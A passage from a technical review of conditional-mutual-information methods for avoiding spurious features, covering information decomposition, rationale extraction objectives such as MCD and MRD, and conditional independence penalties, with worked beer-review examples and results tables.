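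They compute the parts using the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues. The information unique to B is the smallest value of I(Y; B | A) among all joint distributions that preserve each feature's relationship to the label, though the relationship between the features may change. This gives the following division, in bits, for the comments on smell and one other feature.

| Other feature | Redundant | Unique to the comments on smell | Unique to the other feature | Synergistic | CMI of the other feature |
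|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on taste | 0.198 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Badge with 10% errors | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0.211 | 0.211 |
| Badge with 5% errors | 0.531 | 0 | 0.183 | 0.115 | 0.298 |

The badge with 10% errors has no unique information because it has the same relationship to the label as the comments do. When its error rate falls to 5%, the badge has unique information and the comments, which are the direct cause, have none. Unique information therefore depends on how accurately each feature indicates the label, and a cause can have none if the other feature is more accurate.

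Halder and colleagues propose measuring a dataset's spuriousness by the unique information that its spurious features carry about the label. This information is zero exactly when adding suitable noise to the core features could reproduce the spurious features' relationship to the label. In Waterbirds, an image dataset in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, they found more unique information in the background than information of any kind in the bird. Reweighting the data drastically reduced the background's unique information. The measure can help predict which features a model will use, but someone must first decide which features are spurious. The result also depends on how well the method represents the image. Halder and colleagues reduced images to a small number of clusters, and if those clusters had captured the bird perfectly, the background should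 have added no information about the label.

*Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information* (Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta, December 2025) applies the decomposition to graph data, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds. The goal is a network that divides each graph into a causal part, which it uses for prediction, and a spurious part. Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta prove that if the causal part is fully informative, the spurious part has no unique information about the label, only redundant information. If the causal part is only partially informative, the spurious part can have more unique information than the causal part, as with the more accurate badge.

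They use these results to criticise an earlier method, CIGAv2, which maximises the mutual information between the label and each part, and requires the spurious part to be no more informative than the causal part. Maximising the spurious part's mutual information with the label also rewards unique information in that part, which should have none if the causal part is fully informative. If the causal part is only partially informative, the correct division may violate CIGAv2's requirement, so enforcing it can push spurious material into the causal part. Their own objective maximises the sum of the redundant information in the two parts and the mutual information between the label and the causal part, subject to a constraint taken from earlier work.

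The accuracy results are less persuasive than the theoretical argument because the improvements over the best competitors are small. In synthetic graphs with a strong spurious correlation, the method reached 77.8% on shifted data, compared with 76.5% for the best competitor and 50.8% for ordinary training. The first two figures had standard deviations of almost 2 points. When the spurious correlation was weaker, a different competitor did slightly better than the method.

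### Causes only, or the whole boundary

Selecting effects of the label, or other causes of those effects, is an error if the goal is to explain which parts of the input produce the label. It is less obvious that we should discard these features when predicting in new environments, because they carry information about the label that may still be accurate there.

Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) calculate both sides of this trade-off in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*. Strategic classification concerns people who change their features to get a better decision, such as loan applicants responding to a bank's rules. In their graph, income directly affects whether an applicant repays. Education has no direct effect on repayment, but an unmeasured variable U, such as socioeconomic status, affects both.

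They divide the average loss after people have adapted into three parts. One is the randomness that remains even if we know the causal features and U. Another, the transfer error, comes from using a predictor that was optimal before people adapted but no longer is. The third is the cost of not knowing U. For the best classifier restricted to the causal features X_c, this cost equals

I(Y; U | X_c),

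which is at most the entropy of U. An appendix calls this quantity the classifier's "transfer bias", but the main text calls it "incomplete information error", and it is separate from the transfer error. A classifier that also uses the spurious features X_s has the smaller cost I(Y; U | X_c, X_s), because education is evidence about socioeconomic status. The difference between the two, if we ignore the adaptation, is I(Y; X_s | X_c), the CMI that would lead the growing pass to select education.

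In a binary version, let income and U be independent fair coins, and let a certificate match U 90% of the time. Repayment follows income for half the applicants and U for the other half, with 10% errors. Once income is known, learning U reduces uncertainty about repayment by 0.147 bits, while learning the certificate instead reduces it by 0.091 bits. Now suppose every applicant obtains the certificate and nothing else changes.

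| Average loss in bits | Before | After everyone obtains the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using income | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Classifier using income and the certificate | 0.790 | 0.981 |

The classifier that uses only income has no transfer error, because applicants with a given income repay as often as before. Góis and colleagues prove that the other classifier's transfer error has no upper limit. They consider a bank that approves applicants whose estimated probability of repayment is at least τ. Applicants change their features until they just reach τ, and if some of them still default, the loss grows without bound as τ approaches 1. Similarly, Ahuja and colleagues point out that a regression model that puts weight on an effect of the label can have an arbitrarily large error in an environment where that effect takes extreme values, while the error of a model that uses only the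 causes is limited by the noise in the label.

These are worst cases. In simulations where applicants could easily change the spurious feature, Góis and colleagues found that using it was a significant disadvantage, but the classifier using both features remained slightly better when the causal feature was easier to change. The guarantee for causes also requires U to be independent of the causal features. In the beer example, the brand influences the comments on smell, so if it also influenced the annotators directly, rewriting the comments could change how well the comments predict the label.

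Yin, Wang and colleagues, in *Integrating Markov Blanket Discovery into Causal Representation Learning for Domain Generalization*, argue for keeping the whole boundary. In their causal graph, the environment influences the label only through other variables. The boundary blocks every path between the environment and the label, so its relationship to the label is the same in every environment, and no smaller set contains as much information about the label. Their method first learns a list of coordinates from images, then computes I(Y; Zᵢ | all other coordinates) for each coordinate Zᵢ. They prove that under their assumptions this quantity is zero for spurious coordinates and positive for every member of the boundary. They then repeatedly shrink and grow this initial selection until it stops changing, typically after one or two rounds.

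On coloured MNIST with shifted colours, a predictor using only the coordinates they identified as direct causes was 69.8% accurate, compared with 74.1% for one using the whole selected set. They conclude that features other than direct causes can improve prediction in new environments. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, their full method averaged 76.2%, compared with 71.5% for iCaRL, which uses direct causes. On two other image benchmarks, it beat iCaRL by half a percentage point or less.

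The coloured MNIST result is weaker evidence than it seems. In the original version of that dataset, a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, so a model that uses only the digit's shape can be at most about 75% accurate. Yin and colleagues' figures fit this version. The larger set's accuracy of 74.1% suggests that it captured the shape more completely, not that it contained useful effects of the label. The most obvious effect of the label is the digit's colour, which belongs to the true Markov boundary but which a robust model should ignore.

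Colour is also an exception to their argument for invariance. The environment determines how often the colour matches the label, so the environment and the label both cause colour, which makes it a collider between them. Keeping colour in the selected set opens a path from the environment to the label. Yin and colleagues acknowledge a different limitation, that their method cannot yet handle hidden common causes.

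The case for using the whole boundary therefore depends on whether the label's effects, as well as its causes, work the same way everywhere. In the beer example, adding the badge with 10% errors to the comments on smell lowers the average loss from 0.469 to 0.258 bits. If another website awards badges at random, a model trained on the first website's badges has a loss of 0.826 bits there, while the model that uses only the comments stays at 0.469.

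## Training a network with the minimised and maximised forms

The selection procedures in the previous section need a table with one column per feature, but a review has no columns. Its comments on smell can appear anywhere and in any wording, so a method has to find the relevant words in each review separately. Liu and colleagues published two CMI-based objectives for training neural networks to do this. The minimised form minimises the CMI between the label and the words left out, and the maximised form maximises the CMI between the label and the words kept.

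### One network selects words, another predicts the label

Both objectives use rationale extraction, which Lei and colleagues introduced in 2016. One network, the selector, takes the whole review as input and outputs a mask with a 1 for each word to keep and a 0 for each word to drop. The kept part K is the review with the dropped words blanked out, and the left-out part L is the review with the kept words blanked out. A second network, the predictor, receives K and outputs a probability for each label. The kept words serve as the explanation because they are the only words the predictor receives.

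The selector receives no labels showing which words matter. In the original design, the selector and predictor train together to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log₂ q(y | k), where q is the predictor's output. For a perfect predictor, this average equals H(Y | K). Since H(Y) is fixed, minimising H(Y | K) maximises I(Y; K), and researchers call this objective the maximum mutual information criterion.

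On its own, the criterion would allow the selector to keep the entire review. The training loss therefore includes a penalty on the mask m₁, …, mₙ of a review with n words:

Ω = λ₁ | (m₁ + … + mₙ)/n − s | + λ₂ Σ | mₜ − mₜ₋₁ |.

The first term keeps the share of selected words close to a target s, such as 10%. The second counts the places where the selection starts or stops, so it favours a few continuous passages over scattered words. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each term. A choice between 0 and 1 has no gradient, so the selector outputs a probability for each word. Training then samples the mask with Gumbel-softmax, which replaces the abrupt choice with a smooth approximation.

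### The two training objectives

Liu and colleagues proposed the minimised form in 2023 under the name minimum conditional dependence (MCD). It compares the predictor's output for the kept words with its output for the full review, X. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [ p(y) / q(y) ],

which is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Each round of training has two steps:

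1. With the selector fixed, update the predictor to reduce the sum of two cross-entropies, one for predictions from K and one for predictions from X.
2. With the predictor fixed, update the selector to reduce D(q(Y | X) ‖ q(Y | K)) + Ω.

Liu and colleagues published the maximised form, called maximising the remaining discrepancy (MRD), in 2024. It replaces K with L in both steps and reverses the sign of the divergence, so the selector minimises −D(q(Y | X) ‖ q(Y | L)) + Ω. This trains the selector to choose the words whose removal changes the prediction most.

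The MRD predictor trains on full reviews and on left-out words, but never on the kept words alone, so anyone who wants a classifier that relies only on them would have to train another one.

### Why the average divergences equal CMI

Suppose that the predictor outputs the true conditional probabilities. (A later section covers the errors of imperfect predictors.) Averaged over reviews, the divergence in the minimised form is

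E[ D(p(Y | X) ‖ p(Y | K)) ] = Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(y | x) − Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(y | k).

The first sum is −H(Y | X). In the second, the logarithm depends on the review only through its kept part, so we can add up the probabilities of all reviews that share the same k. This gives Σ p(k, y) log₂ p(y | k), which is −H(Y | K). The average divergence is therefore H(Y | K) − H(Y | X). Since K and L together make up X,

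H(Y | K) − H(Y | X) = H(Y | K) − H(Y | K, L) = I(Y; L | K).

Exchanging K and L in this proof gives the corresponding result for the maximised form:

E[ D(p(Y | X) ‖ p(Y | L)) ] = H(Y | L) − H(Y | K, L) = I(Y; K | L).

The average divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. In the beer example, if the selector keeps the comments on smell and leaves out those on taste, the order above gives 0.333 bits, which is I(Y; C | T). The opposite order gives 0.416 bits, which is not a CMI. The 2024 paper uses the opposite order when it introduces the criterion, but its final objective and its code use the order that gives the CMI.

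### Cause, proxy and noise

To compare the objectives, we add a noise feature N to the beer example, such as the colour of the bottle cap. N takes one of two values with equal probability, independently of everything else. We assume the selector can keep only one of C, T and N. All values are in bits.

| Feature kept | I(Y; kept) | Minimised form, I(Y; left-out given kept) | I(Y; left-out) | Maximised form, I(Y; kept given left-out) |
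|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell, C (cause) | 0.531 | 0 | 0.198 | 0.333 |
| Taste, T (proxy) | 0.198 | 0.333 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Bottle cap, N (noise) | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 |

Both forms give the cause the best score. The proxy scores better than noise in the minimised form but ties with it in the maximised form.

### The minimised form has the same optimum as the older criterion

In every row of the table, the first two values add up to 0.531. This follows from the chain rule:

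I(Y; K) + I(Y; L | K) = I(Y; X).

The total on the right does not depend on the selection, so minimising I(Y; L | K) is the same as maximising I(Y; K), and the two criteria rank all selections in the same order. Theorem 1, which Liu and colleagues give as the causal justification for MCD, therefore applies equally well to maximum mutual information, the older criterion to which they present MCD as an alternative. If the selector can keep all the causes, doing so also maximises I(Y; K).

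Any advantage of MCD must therefore come from the way the networks train. Its divergence splits into two parts:

D(q(Y | X) ‖ q(Y | K)) = −Σ q(y | x) log₂ q(y | k) + Σ q(y | x) log₂ q(y | x).

The first part is a cross-entropy like the one in the original design, except that its target is the predictor's probabilities for the full review instead of the annotator's label. For a borderline review, the target might be 60% "good" rather than just "good". The second part does not depend on the selector.

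The other change is to train the predictor on full reviews as well. In the original design, the predictor learns only from the words the selector passes to it. If the selector starts with the comments on taste, the predictor becomes good at using them, which rewards the selector for continuing to choose them. A predictor that also reads full reviews can learn to use the comments on smell before the selector picks them.

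This second change seems more likely to explain any improvement, but Liu and colleagues do not test the two separately. The closest comparison is with DMR, an earlier method that also matched predictions from the selected words to those from the full text, but still maximised mutual information. On hotel reviews labelled for service, DMR scored 43.3 and MCD 47.8 on the F1 measure explained below.

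### The maximised form puts proxies level with noise

Applying the chain rule in the other order gives

I(Y; K | L) = I(Y; X) − I(Y; L).

The maximised form therefore minimises the information about the label in the words left out, which is a different criterion from maximum mutual information. If the words left out include all the causes, they contain all the information about the label, so it makes no difference whether the words kept are a proxy or noise.

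Liu and colleagues argue that this makes the search easier. Under the older criterion, a selector that starts from noise can get stuck at the proxy, because moving there gains 0.198 bits. The gain is the same under MCD, where the loss falls from 0.531 to 0.333. Under MRD, moving from noise to the proxy gains nothing, and only a move towards the cause improves the score.

Other methods keep the older criterion and add a penalty for proxies, which they would have to set precisely to get the same effect. In the beer example, the right penalty for keeping T is 0.198 bits. With a smaller penalty the proxy still ranks above noise, and with a larger one it ranks below. In real data, nobody knows the right value.

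### The length limit affects which form is safer

The comparison so far assumes that the length limit is just large enough for the causes. If the limit is too small, the minimised form can select a proxy. In the previous section's example of reviews with a closing verdict, suppose the selector can keep only one feature. The verdict is not a cause, but it has 0.23 bits of mutual information with the label, while each of the two causes has 0.15 bits. The minimised form therefore selects the verdict. The maximised form scores the verdict at zero and each cause at 0.106 bits, so it selects a cause.

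If the limit is too large, only the maximised form goes wrong. Suppose the selector must keep two of the features C, T and N. The minimised form is zero whichever feature accompanies C, but the maximised form is 0.531 bits for C and T and 0.333 for C and N. Once the cause is removed from the left-out part, the comments on taste are the best evidence about the label there, so removing them too improves the score. The maximised form therefore treats proxies like noise only while the causes are in the left-out part.

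### Selectors can signal the label

In these examples the selector keeps the same features in every review, but a real selector's choice depends on the review. The identities still hold because K and L are still functions of the review, but which words the selector keeps can itself carry information.

Suppose a selector keeps T when the comments on smell are good and N when they are bad. It never keeps C, but its choice between T and N reveals the value of C to the predictor. The minimised form is then zero, its best possible value, although the explanation omits the only cause. Liu and colleagues call this mask correlation and correctly note that C d-separates the mask from the label, but this only helps if C is in the kept part. The maximised form gives this selector zero, its worst score, because C is always in the left-out part.

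Even so, MCD resisted this problem in practice. Liu and colleagues initialised the selector so that its choices already signalled the label, and they tested three strengths of this signal. At the greatest strength, the original design reached an F1 score of 8.8, while MCD reached 63.1. The criterion doesn't rule out such signals, so MCD probably resisted them because its predictor was trained on full reviews.

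In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue that selectors can create spurious correlations in data that have none. They trained a selector on the length and continuity penalty alone, so that it kept an arbitrary 10% of each review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews was right on only about 58% of the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real evidence about the label.

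This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks because the selector never received the labels, so it could not learn to signal them. The predictor also did poorly on new reviews, which suggests that it had memorised the training fragments.

Their second experiment is more convincing. They added an attacker, a third network that selects words from a review to make the predictor output the wrong label. It often succeeded against the original design. They then trained the predictor to give both labels equal probability when shown the attacker's selections, and the attacker's success rate fell to around 50%, about chance. This training also raised the F1 score in all nine tests on beer reviews, by 0.9 to 9.0 points.

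### Results on beer and hotel reviews

Liu and colleagues tested MCD and MRD on BeerAdvocate reviews with labels for appearance, aroma and palate (how the beer feels in the mouth), and on hotel reviews with labels for location, service and cleanliness. They trained separate networks for each label. They used the original, strongly correlated beer reviews, whereas Lei and colleagues had filtered them. The main experiments used gated recurrent units (GRUs), small networks that read a text word by word.

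They scored each selection by comparing it with passages that people had marked in the test reviews. Precision is the share of selected words that people had marked, recall is the share of marked words that were selected, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The table gives F1 scores, as percentages, for selections of about 10% of the words. "Original design" means rationale extraction with maximum mutual information.

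| Label | Original design, 2023 paper | Original design, 2024 paper | MCD | MRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 23.6 | 60.0 | 63.9 | 65.7 |
| Beer aroma | 37.6 | 43.5 | 65.8 | 68.1 |
| Beer palate | 24.0 | 52.4 | 53.1 | 63.5 |
| Hotel location | Not tested | 51.4 | 52.7 | 54.4 |
| Hotel service | 33.5 | 43.1 | 44.7 | 46.3 |
| Hotel cleanliness | Not tested | 35.6 | 35.9 | 36.6 |

The MCD and MRD columns come from the 2024 paper, which gives averages over five runs.

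The two columns for the original design show that MCD's lead is much smaller in the 2024 paper than in the 2023 one. In the 2023 paper, MCD was 40.3 points ahead on beer appearance, but Liu and colleagues had copied the original design's score of 23.6 from earlier work. In the 2024 paper, the same design scores 60.0 on the same kind of data, which reduces MCD's lead to 3.9 points. On beer palate, the lead falls from 29.1 points to 0.7. The 2024 paper credits earlier work for the scores of two other methods but not for this one, so the group had apparently trained it again.

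MCD still beats the original design in all 18 comparisons in the 2024 paper, which cover six labels and selections of about 10%, 20% and 30% of the words. The median lead is 3.3 points. The two largest leads are 22.3 points on beer aroma at 10% and 11.4 on hotel service at 30%, where the original design's results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 21.7 and 11.9 points. This pattern fits the chain rule argument, because if both objectives have the same optimum, MCD should help most where the original design often fails to reach it.

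MRD scores higher than MCD in all 18 comparisons. The 10.4-point gain on beer palate is an outlier, since the median gain is about 1.8 points and the second largest is 4.7. One other method, which adds noise to the selected words, beats MRD on hotel cleanliness at 10%, scoring 37.6 against 36.6.

The results give mixed evidence that the maximised form is weak when the length limit is too large. On beer palate, where people marked 12.4% of the words, MRD's lead over MCD shrinks from 10.4 points at 10% to 3.6 at 20% and 0.1 at 30%, as we would expect if MRD fills the extra space with proxies. But for all three hotel labels the lead is larger at 30% than at 10%, although people marked an even smaller share of the text, so the length limit cannot be the whole explanation.

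Small differences between scores are hard to interpret, partly because the limit on selection length caps the scores. People marked 18.5% of the words as relevant to appearance, so a selection of 10% of the words can include at most 54% of the relevant ones, and its F1 cannot be much above 70 even if every selected word is correct. When 30% of the words are selected, the cap is about 76, and three methods score between 73.3 and 73.5.

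The marked beer reviews are also almost all favourable. Of the 936 for appearance, only 13 have a negative label, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the methods explain negative judgements. The marked hotel reviews are balanced, but there are only about 200 for each label.

### Results with pretrained language models

Replacing the GRUs with a pretrained language model often makes this design perform worse, although it ought to help. BERT, a common choice, has 110 million parameters. On the filtered reviews of beer appearance, where proxies are less of a problem, the original design scored 72.3 with GRUs and 14.7 with BERT. FR, a method in which the selector and predictor share part of their network, fell from 82.8 to 29.8, while MCD rose from 80.1 to 87.1. However, Liu and colleagues warn that results with pretrained models are very sensitive to the training settings, and they recommend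 testing new methods on small models until someone resolves this.

MRD, by contrast, did worse with BERT than with the much smaller GRUs. With BERT and 10% of the words, it scored 54.6 on appearance and 55.1 on aroma, compared with 65.7 and 68.1 with GRUs. It still beat the best earlier BERT method, which scored 39.0 and 49.1, but MRD's BERT score for appearance had a standard deviation of 8.8 points.

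Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*. Each layer of BERT mixes information between words, and by the last layer the representations of different words in a text are very similar, so a selector using them can hardly tell relevant words from punctuation. In 47.7% of test reviews, the original design with BERT predicted the correct label even though it selected less than a fifth of the marked words and at least 30% of its selection was punctuation or function words such as articles and prepositions.

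BERT also seems to strengthen the influence of proxies. Yuan and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the appearance label and tested them on aroma and palate. A BERT classifier did better on both than a GRU classifier that was equally good on appearance. The ratings of different aspects are correlated, so this suggests BERT had picked up more of what the aspects have in common.

Yuan and colleagues' method, PLMR, uses BERT's earlier layers to select words by discarding irrelevant ones in stages, and its later layers for prediction. Its loss includes an increasing function of the difference between two cross-entropies, one for predictions from the selected words, K, and one for those from the full text, X. With perfect predictors, this difference would be H(Y | K) − H(Y | X), which equals I(Y; L | K). PLMR therefore penalises the same quantity as MCD, although Yuan and colleagues arrive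 at it without a causal argument.

With about 10% of the words selected, PLMR scored 70.0 on appearance, 69.2 on aroma and 56.6 on palate, compared with 63.9, 65.8 and 53.1 for MCD. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objectives, because Yuan and colleagues copied MCD's scores from the 2023 paper, where MCD used GRUs. In a separate comparison with other BERT methods, also at 10%, PLMR scored only 56.8 on appearance. The experimental set-up can apparently change a score by 13 points, which is more than most of the differences between methods.

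### Diminishing returns

*Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) criticises maximum mutual information for a problem unrelated to proxies. Once the selector has found part of the relevant passage, the rest may add little information, so training does little to make the selector find it.

For example, suppose two sentences about smell each match the label nine times in ten, with independent errors. The first one a selector finds provides 0.531 bits of information about the label. The second adds only 0.211 bits, although it is just as informative on its own. Later selections don't always add less than earlier ones, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. In the two-coin example from earlier sections, the first coin provides no information and the second provides the whole bit.

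The same criticism applies to MCD, because its loss falls by exactly as much as I(Y; K) rises. MRD reverses the order of the gains. If nothing else in the review is informative, keeping the first sentence gains 0.211 bits and keeping the second gains 0.531. The first gain is smaller because the other sentence is still in the left-out part. MRD therefore gives a weak incentive to start the passage and a strong one to complete it. With exact duplicates, discussed in a later section, keeping the first sentence would gain nothing.

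To check whether returns diminish in practice, they took passages that people had marked, replaced some of the words with random words from the same review, and gave the altered passages to a predictor trained with the original design. As the share of genuine words rose beyond about 60%, accuracy and cross-entropy improved more slowly, while the norm of the predictor's internal representation (its length as a vector) grew faster.

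They therefore propose training the selector to maximise this norm, while the predictor still trains on cross-entropy. They reason that a trained network responds strongly to patterns it has learned and weakly to unfamiliar ones, so a large norm indicates that the network can use the selected words. The table gives F1 scores for selections of about 15% of the words.

| Label | Original design | Norm only | Norm and mutual information |
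|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 66.5 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer aroma | 65.8 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel service | 46.8 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 35.6 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

Combining mutual information with the norm works best for every label, so the results support keeping mutual information and adding the norm to it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the selector is guided by mutual information early in training, when it has found few relevant words, and by the norm later.

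The norm has no causal justification comparable to Theorem 1. It measures what the predictor has learned to use, and a predictor that has learned to rely on comments about taste would respond strongly to them. The paper does not compare the norm with MCD or MRD. The norm's scores with GRUs are hard to compare with those of MCD and MRD because they are for selections of about 15% of the words, rather than 10%, 20% or 30%. With BERT and 10% of the words, the norm scored 49.9 on appearance and 57.6 on aroma, against 54.6 and 55.1 for MRD, so neither is clearly better.

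### Changing the data instead of the objective

In *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Plyler and Chi (2025) address the problem of smell and taste by changing the training data. They first train a selector with maximum mutual information to choose one sentence from each review. They replace that sentence with one the selector chose from a review with the opposite label, and reverse the altered review's label. They then train a new selector on the original and altered reviews together, and repeat the process until the selections stabilise.

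In the beer example, suppose the first selector always chooses the comments on smell. The altered reviews have new comments on smell that fit the new label, but their comments on taste stay the same. The taste therefore matches the label in 75.6% of the original reviews and 24.4% of the altered ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall match rate is 50%, so I(Y; T) falls from 0.198 bits to zero, while I(Y; C) stays at 0.531. The proxy has become noise, as in the maximised form, but here the ordinary criterion can be used unchanged.

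The method needs a reasonably accurate first selector. Plyler and Chi show that, in a simplified model, the error rate falls from round to round only if the first selector's error rate is below a threshold. If it is above the threshold, the process converges on the proxy.

Over three runs, the average precision for smell rose from 56.0% with the original criterion to 93.6%. For palate it rose only from 23.1% to 37.6%, with a standard deviation of 21 points, and for hotel cleanliness it barely changed. The method also improved average precision on two sets of reviews written by a language model, from 50.3% to 63.2% for headphones and from 54.6% to 57.4% for restaurants.

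Plyler and Chi cite MCD but did not run it. Yuan and colleagues did not run it either, and the two 2025 papers from Liu's group leave both MCD and MRD out of their comparisons. None of this later work therefore independently replicates either method.

### Comparison with larger language models

Liu and colleagues also asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B to label reviews and quote the relevant words. With two worked examples in the prompt, its F1 scores were 15.7 for beer appearance and 20.6 for beer aroma, compared with 72.7 and 68.7 for the norm method. It did about as well as the norm method on hotel service and cleanliness. Fine-tuning on the labels raised its beer scores to about 60. The comparison is uneven because the model could quote as much or as little as it liked. The results are also weak evidence of what current models can do, since this is a small model from 2024.

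In the 2024 paper, Liu and colleagues suggest another use for extraction. A small selector could remove irrelevant or biased passages from a large language model's fine-tuning texts, which would also shorten the texts and save memory. They did not test this with MRD.

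## Conditioning on the label, a known confounder or the environment

Every objective so far conditions on part of the input and needs only inputs and labels. These objectives cannot exclude effects of the label, such as the badge, or allow for a brand that influences the annotators directly. Extra data, such as a recorded attribute or the source of each review, can help with both problems. The right variable to condition on then depends on the causal graph.

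### The same comments under two graphs

Suppose first that annotators read the comments on smell, C, and label the smell, Y, as before. Each review comes from one of two websites, and E is the website. Half the comments on smell are positive on one website and 80% are on the other, so the graph is E → C → Y.

Suppose instead that the label records whether a beer has spoiled, and that spoilage causes bad comments on smell. The reviews come from two bars, one where 80% of the beers have spoiled and one where 20% have, so the graph is E → Y → C. In both examples, the comments indicate the correct label nine times in ten, and each source provides half the reviews.

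| Graph | Information between comments and source, given the label | Information between label and source, given the comments |
|---|---|---|
| Websites, E → C → Y | 0.028 bits | 0 |
| Bars, E → Y → C | 0 | 0.105 bits |

Conditioning on the middle variable of each chain blocks the path between the other two. A model should use the comments on smell in both examples, but a penalty on I(C; E | Y) would discourage this for the websites, and a penalty on I(Y; E | C) would discourage it for the bars.

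The methods below cover three situations. Z is the representation that a network learns from the input.

| Situation | Extra data needed | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the input and is correlated with a nuisance attribute S | S for every training example | Predict Y from Z while minimising I(Z; S given Y) |
| A confounder U influences both the input and the label | U for every training example | Maximise I(Z; Y given U) minus a multiple of I(Z; U) |
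| The causes determine the label in the same way everywhere, but other correlations vary | The environment E of every training example | Maximise I(Y; Z) while keeping I(Y; E given Z) at zero |

### When the label causes the input

In the bar example, let S be the bar, and suppose the reviews also comment on the bar itself. These comments identify the correct bar nine times in ten. They help predict spoilage only because one bar has more spoiled beer. All values are in bits.

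| Comments used | Information about the label | Information about the bar | Information about the bar, given the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| On smell | 0.531 | 0.173 | 0 |
| On the bar | 0.173 | 0.531 | 0.358 |
| Both | 0.595 | 0.595 | 0.358 |

A penalty on I(Z; S) would penalize the comments on smell by 0.173 bits, although they carry information about the bar only because they indicate spoilage. Conditioning on the label removes those bits and leaves only the information about the bar that the representation adds to the label.

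Seo, Lee and Han (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation*, derive the same quantity from a graph in which the label and the attribute both affect an image and share a common cause. They add β I(Z; S | Y) to the usual prediction loss, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Computing this CMI as a difference between two estimates of mutual information can make training unstable, so they use the chain rule:

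I(Z, Y; S) = I(Y; S) + I(Z; S | Y).

The network cannot change I(Y; S), so minimising the left-hand side also minimises the CMI, and it takes only one estimator.

They tested the penalty on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, with blond hair as the label and gender as the attribute. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of hair colour and gender. Label noise means changing a fifth of the training labels at random. Group DRO is an existing method that concentrates training on the group with the highest loss.

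| Training method | Estimated CMI | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.435 | 53.2% | 95.1% |
| Ordinary with label noise | 0.286 | 66.9% | 93.8% |
| Ordinary with CMI penalty | 0.111 | 67.4% | 94.5% |
| Group DRO | 0.409 | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| Group DRO with CMI penalty | 0.045 | 85.4% | 94.0% |

The penalty improved worst-group accuracy by 14.2 points and lowered average accuracy only slightly. But label noise, which doesn't require gender labels, did almost as well, and group DRO did better but hardly reduced the CMI. The CMI measures what the representation contains, but the final layer may not use all of it. Seo and colleagues found that refitting only that layer on resampled data raised worst-group accuracy by 19 points without changing the representation. They conclude that accuracy is a poor measure of bias in the features. Similarly, a model's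 predictions can become fairer without a drop in the CMI.

### Kernel and distance penalties

Conditioning on the label divides the data into groups. Networks train on small batches, so each group may contain only a few examples, and if the label is continuous, hardly any two examples share a value. Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, avoid dividing the batch. Their penalty, CIRCE, relies on a result from 1980: Z and S are independent given Y exactly when

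E[ g(Z) · ( h(S, Y) − E[h(S, Y) | Y] ) ] = 0

for all functions g and h with finite variance. One direction is easy to see. If Z and S are independent given Y, then for each value of Y the average of the product is the product of the averages, and the difference in the large brackets averages zero.

For example, let h be 1 if a review comes from the bar with more spoiled beer, and let g be 1 if the comments seem to describe that bar. Among spoiled beers, h averages 0.8, so h minus its average is 0.2 for reviews from that bar and −0.8 for the others. The average product of this difference and g is 0.72 × 0.2 − 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.128, and the unspoiled beers give the same value. If g depends on the comments about smell instead, the average product is zero.

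Only S and Y appear in the large brackets, and neither changes as the network learns. Pogodin and colleagues can therefore estimate E[h(S, Y) | Y] once, before training, on separate data. Earlier penalties of this type also required predicting the representation from the label, again for every batch. CIRCE checks many functions at once using kernels, which measure similarity between pairs of examples. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the penalty is zero exactly when I(Z; S | Y) = 0, although its nonzero values are not in bits. Even in a favourable case, the error of the advance estimate shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes 16 times as many.

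*DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2025) uses conditional distance correlation instead. This measures the extent to which examples that are far apart in one variable are also far apart in another, among examples with similar labels. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is zero exactly when the variables are conditionally independent. *DISCO* applies it to the model's prediction rather than its representation, and allows the nuisance attributes to include intermediate effects of the label as well as variables that are merely correlated with it.

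DISCO was compared with CIRCE and an older kernel penalty on three regression tasks. In one, the model had to predict the pose of a face from a photograph when pose and lighting were correlated in training but not in testing. All three penalties did about equally well on this task and on a similar one with simple shapes. On simulated 3D objects with five nuisance attributes, DISCO did slightly better than the older penalty, and CIRCE performed poorly. DISCO's computation grows with the cube of the batch size instead of its square, but it has only one kernel setting to tune, compared with three for each of the others.

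### Separating coordinates without a recorded attribute

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards, successive observations can replace a recorded attribute. In *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Dunion, McInroe and colleagues trained agents to control simulated objects from images. One task was to balance a pole on a cart. Two versions of the cart had poles of different lengths and needed different strategies. One version was blue in 95% of training episodes and the other was green in 95%, so an agent could rely on colour instead of length.

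Their method, CMID, tries to give correlated features separate coordinates. For each coordinate zₜⁿ at time t, it minimises

I(zₜⁿ; all other coordinates at time t | zₜ₋₁ⁿ, aₜ₋₁),

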